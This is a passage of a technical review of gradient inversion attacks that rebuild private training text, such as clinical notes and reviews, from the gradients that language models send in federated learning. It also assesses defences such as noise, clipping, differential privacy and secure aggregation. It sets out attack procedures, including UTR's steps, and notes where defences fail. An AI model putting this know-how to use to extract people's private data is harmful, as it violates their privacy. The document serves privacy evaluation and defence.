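| 16 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| 32 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| 64 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| 128 | 43.8 | 56.7 |
| 256 | 26.5 | 50.7 |

ROUGE-1 ends at about the same level whether length or batch size increases, at 64.5 for the long text and 60.3 for the batch of 16. The extra loss from length is therefore almost entirely in word order.

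Part of that difference arises because ROUGE-L gives short texts more credit for accidental order. If an attack recovered every token of a text but put them in random order, ROUGE-L would average about 36 for 16 different tokens and only about 11 for 256. This effect is too small to explain the whole result, since the batch of 16 scores 24 points higher on ROUGE-L despite a slightly lower ROUGE-1.

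Each score is an average over only ten batches, so a row with one text per batch uses ten texts. Differences of a few points between neighbouring rows are not reliable.

### Is length or batch size the main obstacle?

According to *SOMP*, the main difficulty comes from larger batches and not from length alone. The argument is that DAGER recovers a single long IMDB review almost perfectly and gets worse only when several reviews share a gradient. The paper's results for the GPT-J model, given here as ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-2, include both short and long texts:

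| Attack and dataset | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 4 | Batch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB, CoLA | 84.7 / 62.5 | 76.7 / 57.2 | 61.8 / 42.6 | 53.5 / 35.1 |
| GRAB, IMDB | 46.1 / 33.4 | 38.1 / 21.7 | 33.1 / 9.2 | 19.7 / 2.0 |
| DAGER, CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 92.9 | 94.8 / 87.8 |
| DAGER, IMDB | 99.2 / 94.3 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 69.3 / 39.2 |
| SOMP, CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.3 | 98.7 / 94.5 |
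| SOMP, IMDB | 99.5 / 96.5 | 98.3 / 93.6 | 94.4 / 89.3 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

The argument holds for DAGER and SOMP on single texts, where a long review lowers their ROUGE-1 by at most one point, but not for GRAB, whose recovery drops more with one long review than with eight short sentences. The paper limits the claim to search-based attacks, though this is easy to miss.

The single-text test could hardly have shown that length was a problem, even for DAGER. The researchers cut every review to 512 tokens, which is below the limit for both models in this comparison. One text of 1,000 tokens would exceed GPT-2's limit of 768, just as two texts of 500 would. The test shows that length does no harm while the total number of tokens stays below d, and the same is true of batch size. In DAGER's own tests, 64 short CoLA sentences on GPT-2 were as easy to recover as one.

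Larger batches also reduce recovery more when the texts are longer. Increasing the batch size from one to eight lowers DAGER's ROUGE-1 by 5 points on CoLA's short sentences and by 30 on IMDB's longer reviews. Eight reviews of 512 tokens would have 4,096 tokens, which equals GPT-J's hidden dimension, so the longest batches are at the limit.

The DAGER scores in this comparison are lower than the attack's original tests would suggest. DAGER's ROUGE-2 was only 87.8 on eight CoLA sentences with GPT-J, although that batch is far below the model's limit. In its own paper, DAGER scored 100 on 16 CoLA sentences with both GPT-2 and Llama 2. Kalikman and colleagues also measured a ROUGE-1 of only 85.8 on eight 16-token texts with Gemma 3, after loosening one of DAGER's thresholds. The fixed thresholds may not transfer well to other models. If so, some of the decline comes from the settings rather than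 the batch size.

The results on GPT-2 are stranger. *SOMP* reports a ROUGE-1 of 68.2 for DAGER on eight IMDB reviews, which would have to average fewer than 96 tokens to stay within GPT-2's limit. If they were much longer, DAGER should have recovered almost nothing, as it did with 64 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. If they were as short as the examples printed in the paper, which have about 10 to 25 words and often seem to lack their middle, DAGER should have recovered them almost perfectly. The paper doesn't give the average length, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

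SOMP's curve doesn't isolate the effect of batch size either, because the researchers widened the attack's search for larger batches. The beam width rose from 2 for a single text to 6 for eight texts and 12 for sixteen, and the pool of candidate tokens more than tripled. This probably explains why SOMP scored higher on IMDB with 16 reviews (76.4) than with 8 (73.5). Running every batch size with the widest beam could separate the two effects.

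A test in five languages offers weaker evidence about length. On the Qwen3 model, when the batch grew from one review to sixteen, SOMP's score fell from 99.7 to 83.5 in English and from 95.7 to 72.8 in French. The researchers suggest that the tokenizer splits French words into more pieces, which makes the texts longer. But they also cut every text to 512 tokens, so the extra pieces could lengthen only reviews that would otherwise fall below that limit. The results table doesn't label the score, and the researchers don't explain where the reviews in other languages came from, although IMDB is an English dataset.

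The results suggest that whether length or batch size limits recovery more depends on the attack and the model. For the span test on a decoder, the total number of tokens matters most. For gradient matching and for attacks on encoders, longer texts usually reduce recovery more than larger batches do, particularly recovery of word order. Larger batches reduce recovery more when an attack on a decoder has to find many first tokens in a noisy gradient.

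### More clients

Adding clients to an aggregate has almost the same effect as enlarging the batch. Suppose four clients each average their gradients over 32 texts, and the server averages the four results. If every text has equal weight, this gives the same gradient that one client would compute from all 128 texts. Shrikanth and colleagues found that adding clients and enlarging the batch reduced recovery by nearly the same amount.

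An evaluator can therefore multiply the number of clients, the batch size and the text length into one total. In the main test by Shrikanth and colleagues, that total was up to 2.7 times the hidden dimension. By the estimates above, DAGER recovers nothing at that ratio, but the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which doesn't rely on the span test, recovered 78.1% of the texts exactly.

Their attack has a different weakness, which is that it loses precision on longer texts. The paper's headline precision is 100%, but precision was lower for texts of 64 or 96 tokens, so an attacker could no longer trust every sentence that passed the check.

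Secure aggregation over many clients protects against an honest-but-curious server by raising the number of tokens behind the gradient the server sees. This does not protect against a malicious server that makes every client except its targets send zero gradients, as the server in MineGrad does.

Attacks that sort tokens into neurons lose accuracy gradually as the total number of tokens grows, because collisions increase steadily. By the formula for *Decepticons*, GPT-2's neurons would separate 97% of 1,000 tokens and 72% of 12,000. Measured position accuracy also fell, from 93.4% on single texts of 512 tokens to 84.1% on the article of about 6,000.

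The scores in the radiology study also fell as the batch grew from 64 to 256 windows, but the formula doesn't fit that attack. It predicts that only 0.03% of tokens would be free of collisions at 256 windows, and the attack recovered about 40% of sentences exactly at 64, well above what the formula would allow. The formula therefore can't be used to extend the study's results to larger batches.

### Telling gradual decline from sudden failure

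An attack that recovers part of every batch can have the same average score as one that recovers some batches completely and others not at all, but the consequences for privacy differ. If DAGER scores 75 on 64 SST-2 texts, the attacker recovers everything that most clients wrote and nothing from the rest, whereas a LAMP score of 75 means that the attacker recovers some words from nearly every client.

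Comparing ROUGE-1 with ROUGE-2 helps to distinguish gradual decline from all-or-nothing recovery. Attacks that decline gradually lose word pairs faster than single words, because one wrong word breaks two pairs. When LAMP's batch on CoLA grew from one to four, ROUGE-1 fell by 24%, while ROUGE-2 fell by 54%, from 47.5 to 21.8. When DAGER's batch of reviews on GPT-2 grew from 32 to 64, both scores fell by more than 97%. If ROUGE-2 stays close to ROUGE-1 while both fall, the attack is probably recovering whole texts or nothing.

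The share of batches recovered completely shows a sudden failure more directly than either score. The exact sentence rate does the same for individual texts, but it measures gradual decline poorly because it ignores partial recovery.

ROUGE-1 can rise with text length even when an attack is failing. On EmbeddingGemma, LAMP's ROUGE-1 was 9.8 for a single text of 16 tokens and 26.8 for one of 256. A longer text contains more common words, and an attack that returns many tokens will match some of them by chance. A test of long texts therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of an unrelated text of the same length, to show how much of the result came from the gradient.

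## How adapters, local training steps and noise change recovery

Clients with the same texts and batch size can send very different gradients, because a client may train only a small part of the model, take many steps before sending anything, or add noise. These choices change how much text an attacker recovers, and some also make the model worse. Scores are out of 100, and the attacker is an honest-but-curious server unless noted.

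### LoRA: the rank replaces the hidden dimension

A client that uses LoRA sends no gradient for the frozen matrix W, only for the thin matrices B and A. DAGER can still attack B, which receives the same inputs as W. If Z holds one input vector per token, the gradient of B is

∂L/∂B = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂(ZB)

Every column is again a weighted sum of the inputs, but there are only r columns, where r is the rank. The span test therefore works only when there are fewer than r tokens, instead of fewer than d.

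Past this limit, LoRA's r columns cannot span all the inputs, so the true tokens fail the test, as they did in the two-token example when the columns spanned only a line. Too many tokens cause the opposite error with a full gradient, where the columns span the whole space and every candidate passes.

*DAGER* reports one LoRA test, at rank 256 on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, with a ROUGE-1 of 94.8 and a ROUGE-2 of 94.2. The paper's text describes a batch of four reviews, but the caption of its results table implies 16. Four is more likely, because four reviews have about 82 words, while 16 have about 330, which would exceed the limit set by the rank.

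The paper tested no lower rank. At a rank of 16, the condition allows at most 15 tokens, fewer than a typical review contains, so the scores near 95 are little evidence of how much text an attacker could recover from a client using that rank. An attacker might raise the limit by combining the gradients of the query, key and value matrices, which share their inputs, but the paper does not try this. MineGrad showed that a low rank does not give the same protection against a malicious server.

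Recovery also depends on when in training the attack happens. LoRA training normally starts with A at zero. B affects the output only through A, so B's gradient is also zero at the first step, and its rank stays low for the next few steps. *DAGER* tested its attack after three passes of training. An evaluator who attacked a fresh LoRA model would find no leak through B and might wrongly conclude that LoRA is safe.

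### UTR: rebuilding text from adapter gradients

Bottleneck adapters, which are small networks between frozen layers, are another way to train only a small part of a model. An adapter shortens each token's vector of d numbers, sets negative values to zero, and expands the result back to d numbers.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* presents an attack on these adapters called UTR. It assumes one adapter directly after the embedding table and others between the transformer blocks, and works as follows:

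1. For each neuron in the first layer of the embedding adapter, divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Each ratio is a mixture of the private embeddings.
2. Test every token in the vocabulary against the span of these mixtures. The tokens that pass form the bag.
3. Build sentences from the bag one token at a time, and drop any that repeat a word, break a grammar rule or make little sense.
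4. Run each remaining beginning through the frozen layers, and test the result against the span from the next adapter's gradient.
5. Keep the beginnings that fit best and extend them again.

Steps 2 and 4 apply DAGER's test to the adapters. The division in step 1 only rescales each neuron's gradient, so it doesn't change the span. The number of bottleneck neurons replaces the hidden dimension in the test.

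Step 3 could hurt recovery of unusual text, since a grammar checker may reject the clipped phrases of a medical note. Anyone reimplementing the attack would also need to check the repetition rule, because the paper describes it as rejecting the same word twice in a row, while a comment in the published algorithm describes it as rejecting any word already in the sentence. The second version would rule out every sentence that uses "the" twice.

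UTR's ROUGE-1 was at least 99.8 on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B with batches of up to eight texts. The table gives ROUGE-1 for larger batches.

| Model | Dataset | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Large | SST-2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The size of the bottleneck explains the failures on GPT-2 Large better than one-way attention, which is the paper's explanation. Qwen2.5 is also a decoder, although the paper lists it as bidirectional. In these tests the bottleneck was half as wide as the model's hidden dimension, so it had 640 neurons for GPT-2 Large. By the paper's average lengths, 32 reviews have about 670 words and 64 have about 1,340, so both batches have more words than the bottleneck has neurons.

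The perfect scores on Qwen are harder to explain. A batch of 128 reviews has about 2,690 words, but the bottleneck has only 2,048 neurons by the paper's figures. The paper counts only distinct tokens, which is correct for step 2 because Qwen adds no position vectors to its embeddings. But in step 4, the same word has a different vector in each context, so the total number of tokens should matter.

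The paper's test of different bottleneck sizes also conflicts with the table. At every size tested, including the one used in the main tests, at most 95% of the sentences were recovered from single texts and at most 75% in batches of 32.

The LAMP scores used for comparison match those in *DAGER* for full fine-tuning, with the BERT and GPT-2 columns swapped, so they do not show how LAMP performs on adapters. UTR's basic finding, that adapter gradients reveal text when the tokens fit within the bottleneck, follows from the mathematics, but the near-perfect rates need confirmation.

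Changing the adapter reduced recovery. Replacing the activation function with GELU, a smoother function that does not set all negative values to zero, lowered recovery by about 15%. Using adapters three layers deep lowered it by about 10% at batch sizes below 64 and by about 80% at larger sizes. The paper does not report how either change affected model quality.

### Several local steps before sending

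Under FedAvg, the server receives only the total weight change after several local steps. If the learning rate is small, the weights barely move between steps, and the total is close to a sum of gradients computed at the starting weights.

Balunović and colleagues tested LAMP on BERT-base and found that four small local steps on one sentence each protected the text about as much as a single gradient from four sentences. The client trained on CoLA sentences at a learning rate of 0.00005. After the four steps, the recovered text scored 66.5, 21.0 and 55.1 on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, compared with 66.2, 21.8 and 55.2 for the single gradient.

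The span test also carries over. If Z_t holds the inputs at step t and Q_t the queries, the total change in the query weights is

−η · Σ_t Z_tᵀ · ∂L/∂Q_t

The inputs to the first attention layer do not depend on the attention weights. If the client also leaves the embeddings and any scaling before that layer unchanged, Z_t is the same at every step and can be factored out of the sum. The columns then lie in the same span as before. At the second layer, the inputs change slightly with each step, so the test is only approximate.

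*DAGER* measures the effect of local training on recovery, using GPT-2 and 16 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The standard client makes ten passes over its reviews in mini-batches of four, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each pair of columns varies one setting and shows the resulting ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-1 was at most two points higher.

| Passes | ROUGE-2 | Learning rate | ROUGE-2 | Mini-batch size | ROUGE-2 |
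|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0 | 0.00001 | 99.8 | 2 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 96.8 | 0.00005 | 99.6 | 4 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 94.7 | 0.0001 | 94.7 | 8 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 95.3 | 0.0005 | 82.2 | 16 | 99.8 |

The learning rate matters most because it determines how far the second layer's inputs drift. Even in the worst setting, with 40 steps at the highest rate, ROUGE-2 stayed above 80. A client could not raise the rate much further because, according to the paper, rates of 0.001 and above are typically too high for the model to converge.

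Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in exact recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. Their attack compares gradients closely, so large changes in the weights should have disrupted it. This suggests that the weights barely moved in these tests. For the Gboard attack, longer local training made word order easier to recover.

### Lower numerical precision

Training software often stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 to save memory, so any protection this gave would require little change to training. *DAGER* reports ROUGE scores above 99 at 16-bit precision, both for a single review on Llama 3 70B and for batches of 32 on Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to contradict the result of Kalikman and colleagues, who ran DAGER on 16-bit (BF16) gradients from Gemma 3 and recovered nothing.

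The two tests may differ in what was rounded. *DAGER* describes quantised models, but the gradients may not have had the same precision, and the paper doesn't name the 16-bit format. Evaluators should therefore state the precision of the weights and gradients separately.

Rounding gradients to BF16 had little effect on TIGER, which has no fixed threshold. In batches of four, its ROUGE-1 fell from 99.1 to 94.5 on the decoder and from 72.2 to 65.5 on the encoder. Defeating one attack is therefore weak evidence that rounding protects privacy.

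### Noise, and what it costs the model

A client can also add noise to every entry of its gradient, usually random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. More noise hides more of the text but also disturbs training, so a recovery score under noise means little without a measure of the model's quality.

Balunović and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on CoLA with each level of noise and measured its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. They also attacked single sentences at the same noise levels. The last three columns give ROUGE-L.

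| Noise σ | Model quality (MCC) | LAMP, cosine loss | LAMP, TAG's distance | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.551 | 69.4 | 64.1 | 50.8 |
| 0.002 | 0.526 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 49.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.464 | 39.7 | 60.9 | 47.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.364 | 27.6 | 60.6 | 46.2 |

With TAG's distance, the strongest noise lowers ROUGE-L by only 17%, while it lowers the model's MCC by 35%. An evaluator who tested only the cosine version would conclude that the same noise stops most of the leak. The cosine loss gives every layer equal weight, probably including layers whose gradients are so small that the noise overwhelms them.

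Span-based attacks are more sensitive to noise because it spreads the gradient over the whole space. DAGER therefore adapts its attack by fixing the rank at 100 and averaging distances over several layers. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for this version on single Rotten Tomatoes reviews and for TIGER on texts of 16 tokens.

| Noise σ | DAGER, GPT-2, one text | TIGER, Gemma 3, one text | TIGER, Gemma 3, eight texts |
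|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 74.0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.00005 | 46.9 | 95.9 | 39.7 |
| 0.0001 | 20.7 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.0005 | 5.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.001 | not tested | 71.1 | 19.4 |

Kalikman and colleagues also ran DAGER on Gemma 3, where it scored zero at every noise level. They describe using fixed thresholds and do not mention the adaptations for noise, which probably explains much of the difference from the result reported in the DAGER paper.

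On GPT-2, noise with a σ of 0.001 or more reduced classification accuracy from over 87% to below 80%. On Gemma 3, multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01. A σ of 0.001, well below that threshold, removed most of TIGER's recovery from batches of eight, but recovery from a single text still scored 71.1.

It took less noise to disrupt recovery from encoders. Adding noise with a σ of 0.00001 reduced TIGER's ROUGE-1 on EmbeddingGemma from 90.8 to 48.1 for one text and from 60.3 to 22.3 for batches of 16. LAMP scored 22.9 on the same noisy batches, so TIGER no longer had an advantage over it.

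Noise with the same σ can have a weak effect in one model and a strong effect in another. Noise on N entries has a total length of about σ√N, and its effect depends on this length relative to the gradient's. For BERT-base's 110 million weights, a σ of 0.001 gives noise with a length of about 10. Reports of noise tests would be easier to compare if they also gave the length of the gradient.

### Why no exact sentences does not mean no leaked words

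When Shrikanth and colleagues added noise to the gradients in their main test, exact recovery fell from 100 of 128 reviews to none at every noise level they tried. Their attack stopped working, but the noisy gradients may still reveal some words.

Noise disrupts the close fit that the attack's check requires, so the attack can reject a correct sentence even after finding it.

An attacker may also still be able to tell which words a client used after noise is added. In Pythia, the embedding row of an unused token has a gradient of zero. If the row has 768 entries and the noise has a σ of 0.0001, the noise gives that gradient a length of about 0.0001 × √768, or 0.003. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gradient for "morphine" had a length of 0.05 before the noise. It would still stand out clearly, so an attacker could learn that the client wrote "morphine" even if the exact sentence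 rate was zero.

At the highest noise level Balunović and colleagues tested, LAMP with TAG's distance still had a ROUGE-1 of 69.6 and a ROUGE-2 of 29.4. Shrikanth and colleagues report neither word overlap nor model quality under noise, so their test doesn't show how much text leaked or how much the defence reduced model quality.

### Clipping and pruning

Clipping limits the length of the gradient. If g is longer than a chosen limit C, the client sends

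g · C / ‖g‖

In Shrikanth and colleagues' test, the attack recovered 100 of 128 reviews with or without clipping. Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction. The attack estimates the scale of each sentence, and the span and the cosine are the same at any scale. In the first toy example, halving both the weight gradient of (1, 1.5) and the bias gradient of 0.5 still gives a ratio of (2, 3). Shrikanth and colleagues did not report how clipping affected the model.

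Pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. With 90% of the entries removed, UTR's recovery was about 60 to 65. It fell to about 25 at 99% and below 5 at 99.9%. The paper calls the 99.9% setting destructive to the model but doesn't report the model's accuracy at any of the three settings.

### What differential privacy adds

Noise that defeats a known attack may not defeat a better one. Differential privacy instead limits how much one person's data can affect anything an observer sees. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one text, and let S be any set of possible updates. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

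P(update from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(update from D′ is in S) + δ

With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, including a text can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. This bound holds for every attack, including future ones. An attacker could still guess a common phrase, but the guess would depend little on the private text.

The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each text's gradient to a maximum length C, adds noise in proportion to C, and tracks ε over all the rounds. The guarantee depends on clipping, even though clipping alone hides nothing, because without it an unusual text could have a gradient too long for the noise to hide. Balunović and colleagues point out that their noise would amount to DP-SGD only if clipping were added. No ε is given for any of the noise tests described here, so they don't show how strong a formal guarantee would be.

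A privacy guarantee for individual texts gives weaker protection to a patient who appears in 50 notes. Protecting everything a client holds requires clipping and noise at the level of the client's whole update.

The UTR paper comes closest to testing DP-SGD. It uses a clipping limit of 1 and defines σ as a multiple of that limit, so its σ cannot be compared with the σ in the tables above. At σ = 0.01, recovery was still about 100. At 1.5, it was about 15 on BERT and 0 on Qwen, and at 2 it was below 2 on BERT. The paper's text gives lower thresholds than its table.

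The paper concludes that noise this strong makes the model unusable, but it reports BERT's accuracy only at a σ of 0.0001 (81.2%) and 10 (69.2%). The loss of accuracy at 1.5 or 2, where the defence starts to work, is unknown. The setup is also flawed because the server adds the noise, even though it is the attacker. For the defence to protect them, clients have to add the noise before the server can read their updates.

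### Secure aggregation

In a simple version of secure aggregation, pairs of clients hide their gradients with secret random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two clients hold the values 4 and 9 and agree on the number 7. The first adds it and sends 11, and the second subtracts it and sends 2. The server gets the correct sum of 13, but neither message alone reveals the sender's value.

*DAGER* recommends secure aggregation as a safeguard, and Kalikman and colleagues list it among the defences they have not yet studied. Secure aggregation affects recovery like a larger batch does. It adds no noise, and the sum of the clients' updates still depends on every client's text.

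In Shrikanth and colleagues' work, a curious client recovered 78.1% of sentences exactly from a combined gradient. This is the best indication of how much text can still be recovered under secure aggregation, where the server would receive much the same kind of sum, although the researchers did not test such a server.

The server also can no longer tell which client wrote a sentence. This protects the author of a generic film review, but not the author of a message that contains their address. With only two clients, the protection disappears if one of them works with the server. In a larger group, a malicious server can still isolate its targets, as in MineGrad.

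Secure aggregation does not directly reduce the model's accuracy, because the server applies the same sum as before, but it requires more computation and messages from the clients. When it is combined with differential privacy, each client can add only a share of the noise, because the server sees only the total. The model can then lose less accuracy than if each client had to add enough noise to hide its own gradient.

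## Checking and comparing reported scores

Readers can find many errors in a reported score without rerunning the attack, because papers usually include enough numbers and examples to check it. These details often also explain why two papers report very different results for the same attack.

### Faults in the scoring software

When DAGER attacked single SST-2 texts on GPT-2, it scored 100 on ROUGE-1 but 86.0 on ROUGE-2, because the scoring library gave single-word texts a ROUGE-2 of zero. The margin of error supports this explanation. If 14 of the 100 texts scored 0 and the other 86 scored 100, the 95% margin would be about 7.0 points, which is what *DAGER* reports.

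This fault produces a false trend. As the batch grows from 1 text to 16, ROUGE-2 rises from 86.0 to 94.6, as if larger batches were easier to attack, while ROUGE-1 stays at 100. ROUGE-2 rises because single-word texts happened to make up 14% of the 100 texts in the smaller test but only about 5% of the 1,600 texts in the larger one.

With 64 texts, ROUGE-1 is 92.9 and ROUGE-2 is 85.0. Single-word texts, which contain no word pairs, probably account for more than six points of this roughly eight-point gap. A gap this size would normally mean that the attack recovered words but did not keep adjacent words together.

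The researchers knew about the fault but kept it to avoid rerunning the earlier attacks, whose scores it had also lowered. If LAMP attacked the same 100 texts, leaving out the 14 that are single words would raise its ROUGE-2 from 31.8 to 37.0.

Shrikanth and colleagues define BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2 as zero when a text has no word pairs, so a perfectly recovered one-token text counts as an exact match but scores zero on both.

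Evaluators can catch this problem by scoring every original against itself before running an attack. Any score below 100 must come from the software. This check does not reveal settings that affect only imperfect recoveries, such as whether the software ignores punctuation, reduces words to their stems or smooths zero counts in BLEU. A report should therefore name the software, its version and its settings.

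### What a percentage reveals about the unit

When the number of texts is known, the percentage recovered can take only certain values. An attack on 128 texts can recover 100 (78.1%) or 101 (78.9%), but not 78.5%.

This check helps with the two conflicting sets of results in the radiology study by Parampottupadam and colleagues. In the second set, the exact sentence rates for batches of 64 include 64.69%, 69.06% and 74.69%, which are 207, 221 and 239 out of 320. The other six rates at that batch size are also whole numbers of 320ths. Five runs of 64 windows make 320, so the rates in the second set are almost certainly shares of 32-token windows. The paper defines its exact rate over sentences ending at punctuation marks, and 64 windows would rarely contain exactly 64 such sentences.

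The original rate of 42.1% does not fit this pattern, since 134 of 320 is 41.9% and 135 of 320 is 42.2%. The two sets therefore probably used different units, which may explain part of the gap between them.

The choice of set also changes the conclusion about batch size. For discharge summaries with GPT-2's tokenizer, increasing the batch from 64 to 256 windows lowers the exact recovery rate from 42.1% to 37.3% in the original results and from 64.7% to 27.3% in the second set. The original results suggest that larger batches give little protection, while the second set suggests that they prevent more than half of the exact recoveries.

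### Sentences and clinical terms

The same study reports two very different measures of how much text leaked from discharge summaries. The attack recovered about 40% of sentences exactly, but a much smaller share of a list of 1,440 clinical terms:

| Tokenizer | Exact sentences, batch of 64 | Clinical terms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RadBERT | 42.3% | 260 (18.1%) |
| GPT-2 | 42.1% | 180 (12.5%) |
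| Llama 2 | 39.4% | 136 (9.4%) |

The sentence rate counts every occurrence of a sentence, whereas the term rate counts each distinct term once. Suppose 100 discharge letters have ten sentences each, and the same four sentences appear in every letter. An attack that recovered only those four would have an exact sentence rate of 40% but reveal nothing about any individual patient. One of the letters printed in the study contains several sentences that could be standard, including "You may climb stairs".

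If the attack recovers all kinds of sentences equally well, the term rate should be at least 42%. A term that occurs in one sentence would have a 42% chance of recovery, and a term that occurs in three would have an 80% chance, because recovering any one of the three sentences would be enough. The actual rates of 9% to 18% suggest that the exactly recovered sentences contain unusually few clinical terms.

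Another possible explanation is that many terms on the list never occurred in the text under attack. The researchers took the list from 100 original summaries and searched for its terms in 100 reconstructed ones, but they do not state whether these were the same summaries.

Parampottupadam and colleagues conclude from the term count that the leak goes beyond boilerplate. This is probably true, since the three tokenizers together exposed 380 terms, but the count doesn't show how much of the 40% was boilerplate. To find out, they could calculate the exact sentence rate separately for sentences that occur in only one patient's records.

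A nearly complete reconstruction can also lack the text's most important word. In a printed example, a liver report of about 62 words, the reconstruction with GPT-2's tokenizer is missing only seven words, but two of them are occurrences of "cirrhosis", the patient's diagnosis. A doctor might still guess the diagnosis from the rest.

The term count can also miss serious leaks. A chest X-ray record printed in the study begins with two eight-digit numbers, apparently the dataset's identifiers for the patient and the examination. The attack recovered both numbers with two of the tokenizers and only one with the third. Neither number would count as a clinical term, but a record number can identify a patient more directly than a diagnosis can. The datasets' publishers had already removed most names and other direct identifiers, so the study could not measure how often the attack would recover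 them.

### Averages and single rounds

An average over many training rounds can hide one very damaging round. If 199 rounds each leak 5% of a client's sentences and one leaks 90%, the average is only 5.4%.

Parampottupadam and colleagues report that leakage varied substantially between rounds, and that some rounds with batches of 256 leaked about as much as rounds with batches of 64. They plot this variation but do not give numbers for individual rounds.

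The claim is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The paper reports a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across the five runs, and none of five values can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from their average. So with GPT-2's tokenizer on discharge summaries, the exact sentence rate could not have been above 39.1% in any run at batch size 256 or below 40.3% in any run at batch size 64.

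Both statements can be true only if each run averages several rounds that differ widely. The paper's settings list one simulated round per measurement but do not make clear how many measurements a run includes. In the second set of results, the rates at the two batch sizes are even further apart.

A single round with high leakage is enough to expose a patient, so a report should give the highest leakage in any round. It should also give the number of rounds tested, because the highest value tends to rise as evaluators test more rounds.

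### When two scores disagree

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, studied decentralised federated learning, in which participants average their models with their neighbours' without a central server. Colluding participants separate another participant's update from these averages and reconstruct that participant's text. The method often produces several possible solutions, only one of which is correct.

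One of the private messages was "@LAmale really? They're a band good music!" The table compares the texts from the correct solution with those from a false one.

| Solution | Recovered text | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "@Lameah They're a really good band! music" | 0.625 | −0.474 |
| False | "@Lamem They're a good band!" | 0.571 | 0.255 |

The correct solution has the higher ROUGE-L score, but the false one has a much higher BERTScore. The correct solution's negative BERTScore suggests that the researchers used a common rescaling, in which zero is roughly the score of two unrelated sentences. On that scale, the correct solution would resemble the original less than a random sentence does, which is clearly wrong when you read the two texts.

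Readers can recalculate ROUGE-L by hand. The score of 0.625 is correct if "They're" counts as two words, as it does in some software, but the score is 0.571 if it counts as one. This difference is as large as the one between the two solutions in the table.

Another printed score does not match its text. The false solution for a longer message, "mmmm Why can't anyone find them They hurt", is listed with a ROUGE-L of 0.071. However, the words "why", "can't", "find" and "hurt" occur in the same order in the original, which gives a score of about 0.32. Checking a few printed examples this way takes minutes and can reveal errors that averages would hide.

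In this test, the attacker recovered each message's embedding perfectly for the correct solution, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The errors came from vec2text, the program that converted the embeddings back into words, so neither score measures what leaked from the update. A better converter could recover more of the text from the same leak. If an attack has a final step like this, evaluators should score the result before and after it.

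### Selection and favourable assumptions

Reporting the best result can make an attack look much stronger than it usually is. If an attack's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.50, but the best of 20 attempts would average 0.95. FILM's best ROUGE-L on batches of 128 Enron emails was 0.72, while its average was 0.29. An attacker also could not choose the best result, because doing so requires the original text.

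Selection can favour the older attack too. *DAGER* compares its results with whichever version of LAMP had the higher ROUGE-1 in each test. This makes the comparison harder for DAGER but overstates how well an attacker using LAMP could expect to do, because the attacker would have to choose a version without knowing the scores.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows can also raise scores. If the attacker knows the length of each text, the output always has the right length, so BLEU's brevity penalty never applies. Knowing the labels made no clear difference to GRAB, but it could matter more when a task has many classes. Attacks such as FILM, which rely on the model's own predictions, recover private text more easily if the model has already trained on it.

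The stated size of a test may also be misleading. Shrikanth and colleagues calculate the number of tokens by multiplying the number of texts by the maximum length. By this count, the number of tokens in their main test on SST-2 reviews was 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. But SST-2 texts typically have only 4 to 13 words. If the reviews averaged ten tokens, the total would be only 1.7 times the hidden dimension. Evaluators should exclude padding when they count tokens.

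### A baseline without the gradient

A language model can produce text that resembles a private record without any information from the gradient. Suppose it generates "the patient was given two tablets of aspirin" as a likely hospital record. This output scores 0.63 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against our original sentence, "the patient was given ten milligrams of morphine", although it gets the drug and the dose wrong.

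To separate guessing from leakage, evaluators can run a baseline as follows:

1. Give a language model everything the attacker knows except the gradient, such as the subject, the text lengths and the labels.
2. Generate as many texts as the attack returns.
3. Pair and score them in the same way as the attack's output, including any selection of the best result.
4. Report both scores.

If the attack scores 0.75 and the baseline scores 0.63, the gradient accounts for only about a third of the possible improvement over the baseline, since (0.75 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) is about 0.32.

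When two scores are compared, guesses must be paired with originals in the same way for both, because pairing can raise a guess's score. With 128 guesses and 128 originals, some pairs will look similar by chance, and the matching step tends to select those pairs.

For text with a lot of boilerplate, real records from other clients make a better baseline than generated ones. Parampottupadam and colleagues divided their reports among six clients at random. They could score one client's reports as reconstructions of another's. Any exact matches would be sentences that did not have to come from the gradient.

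Shrikanth and colleagues ran the closest existing test to a full baseline. They removed the gradient from their search for sentences and recovered none exactly, but their attack still used the gradient to get its list of tokens and to check every sentence.

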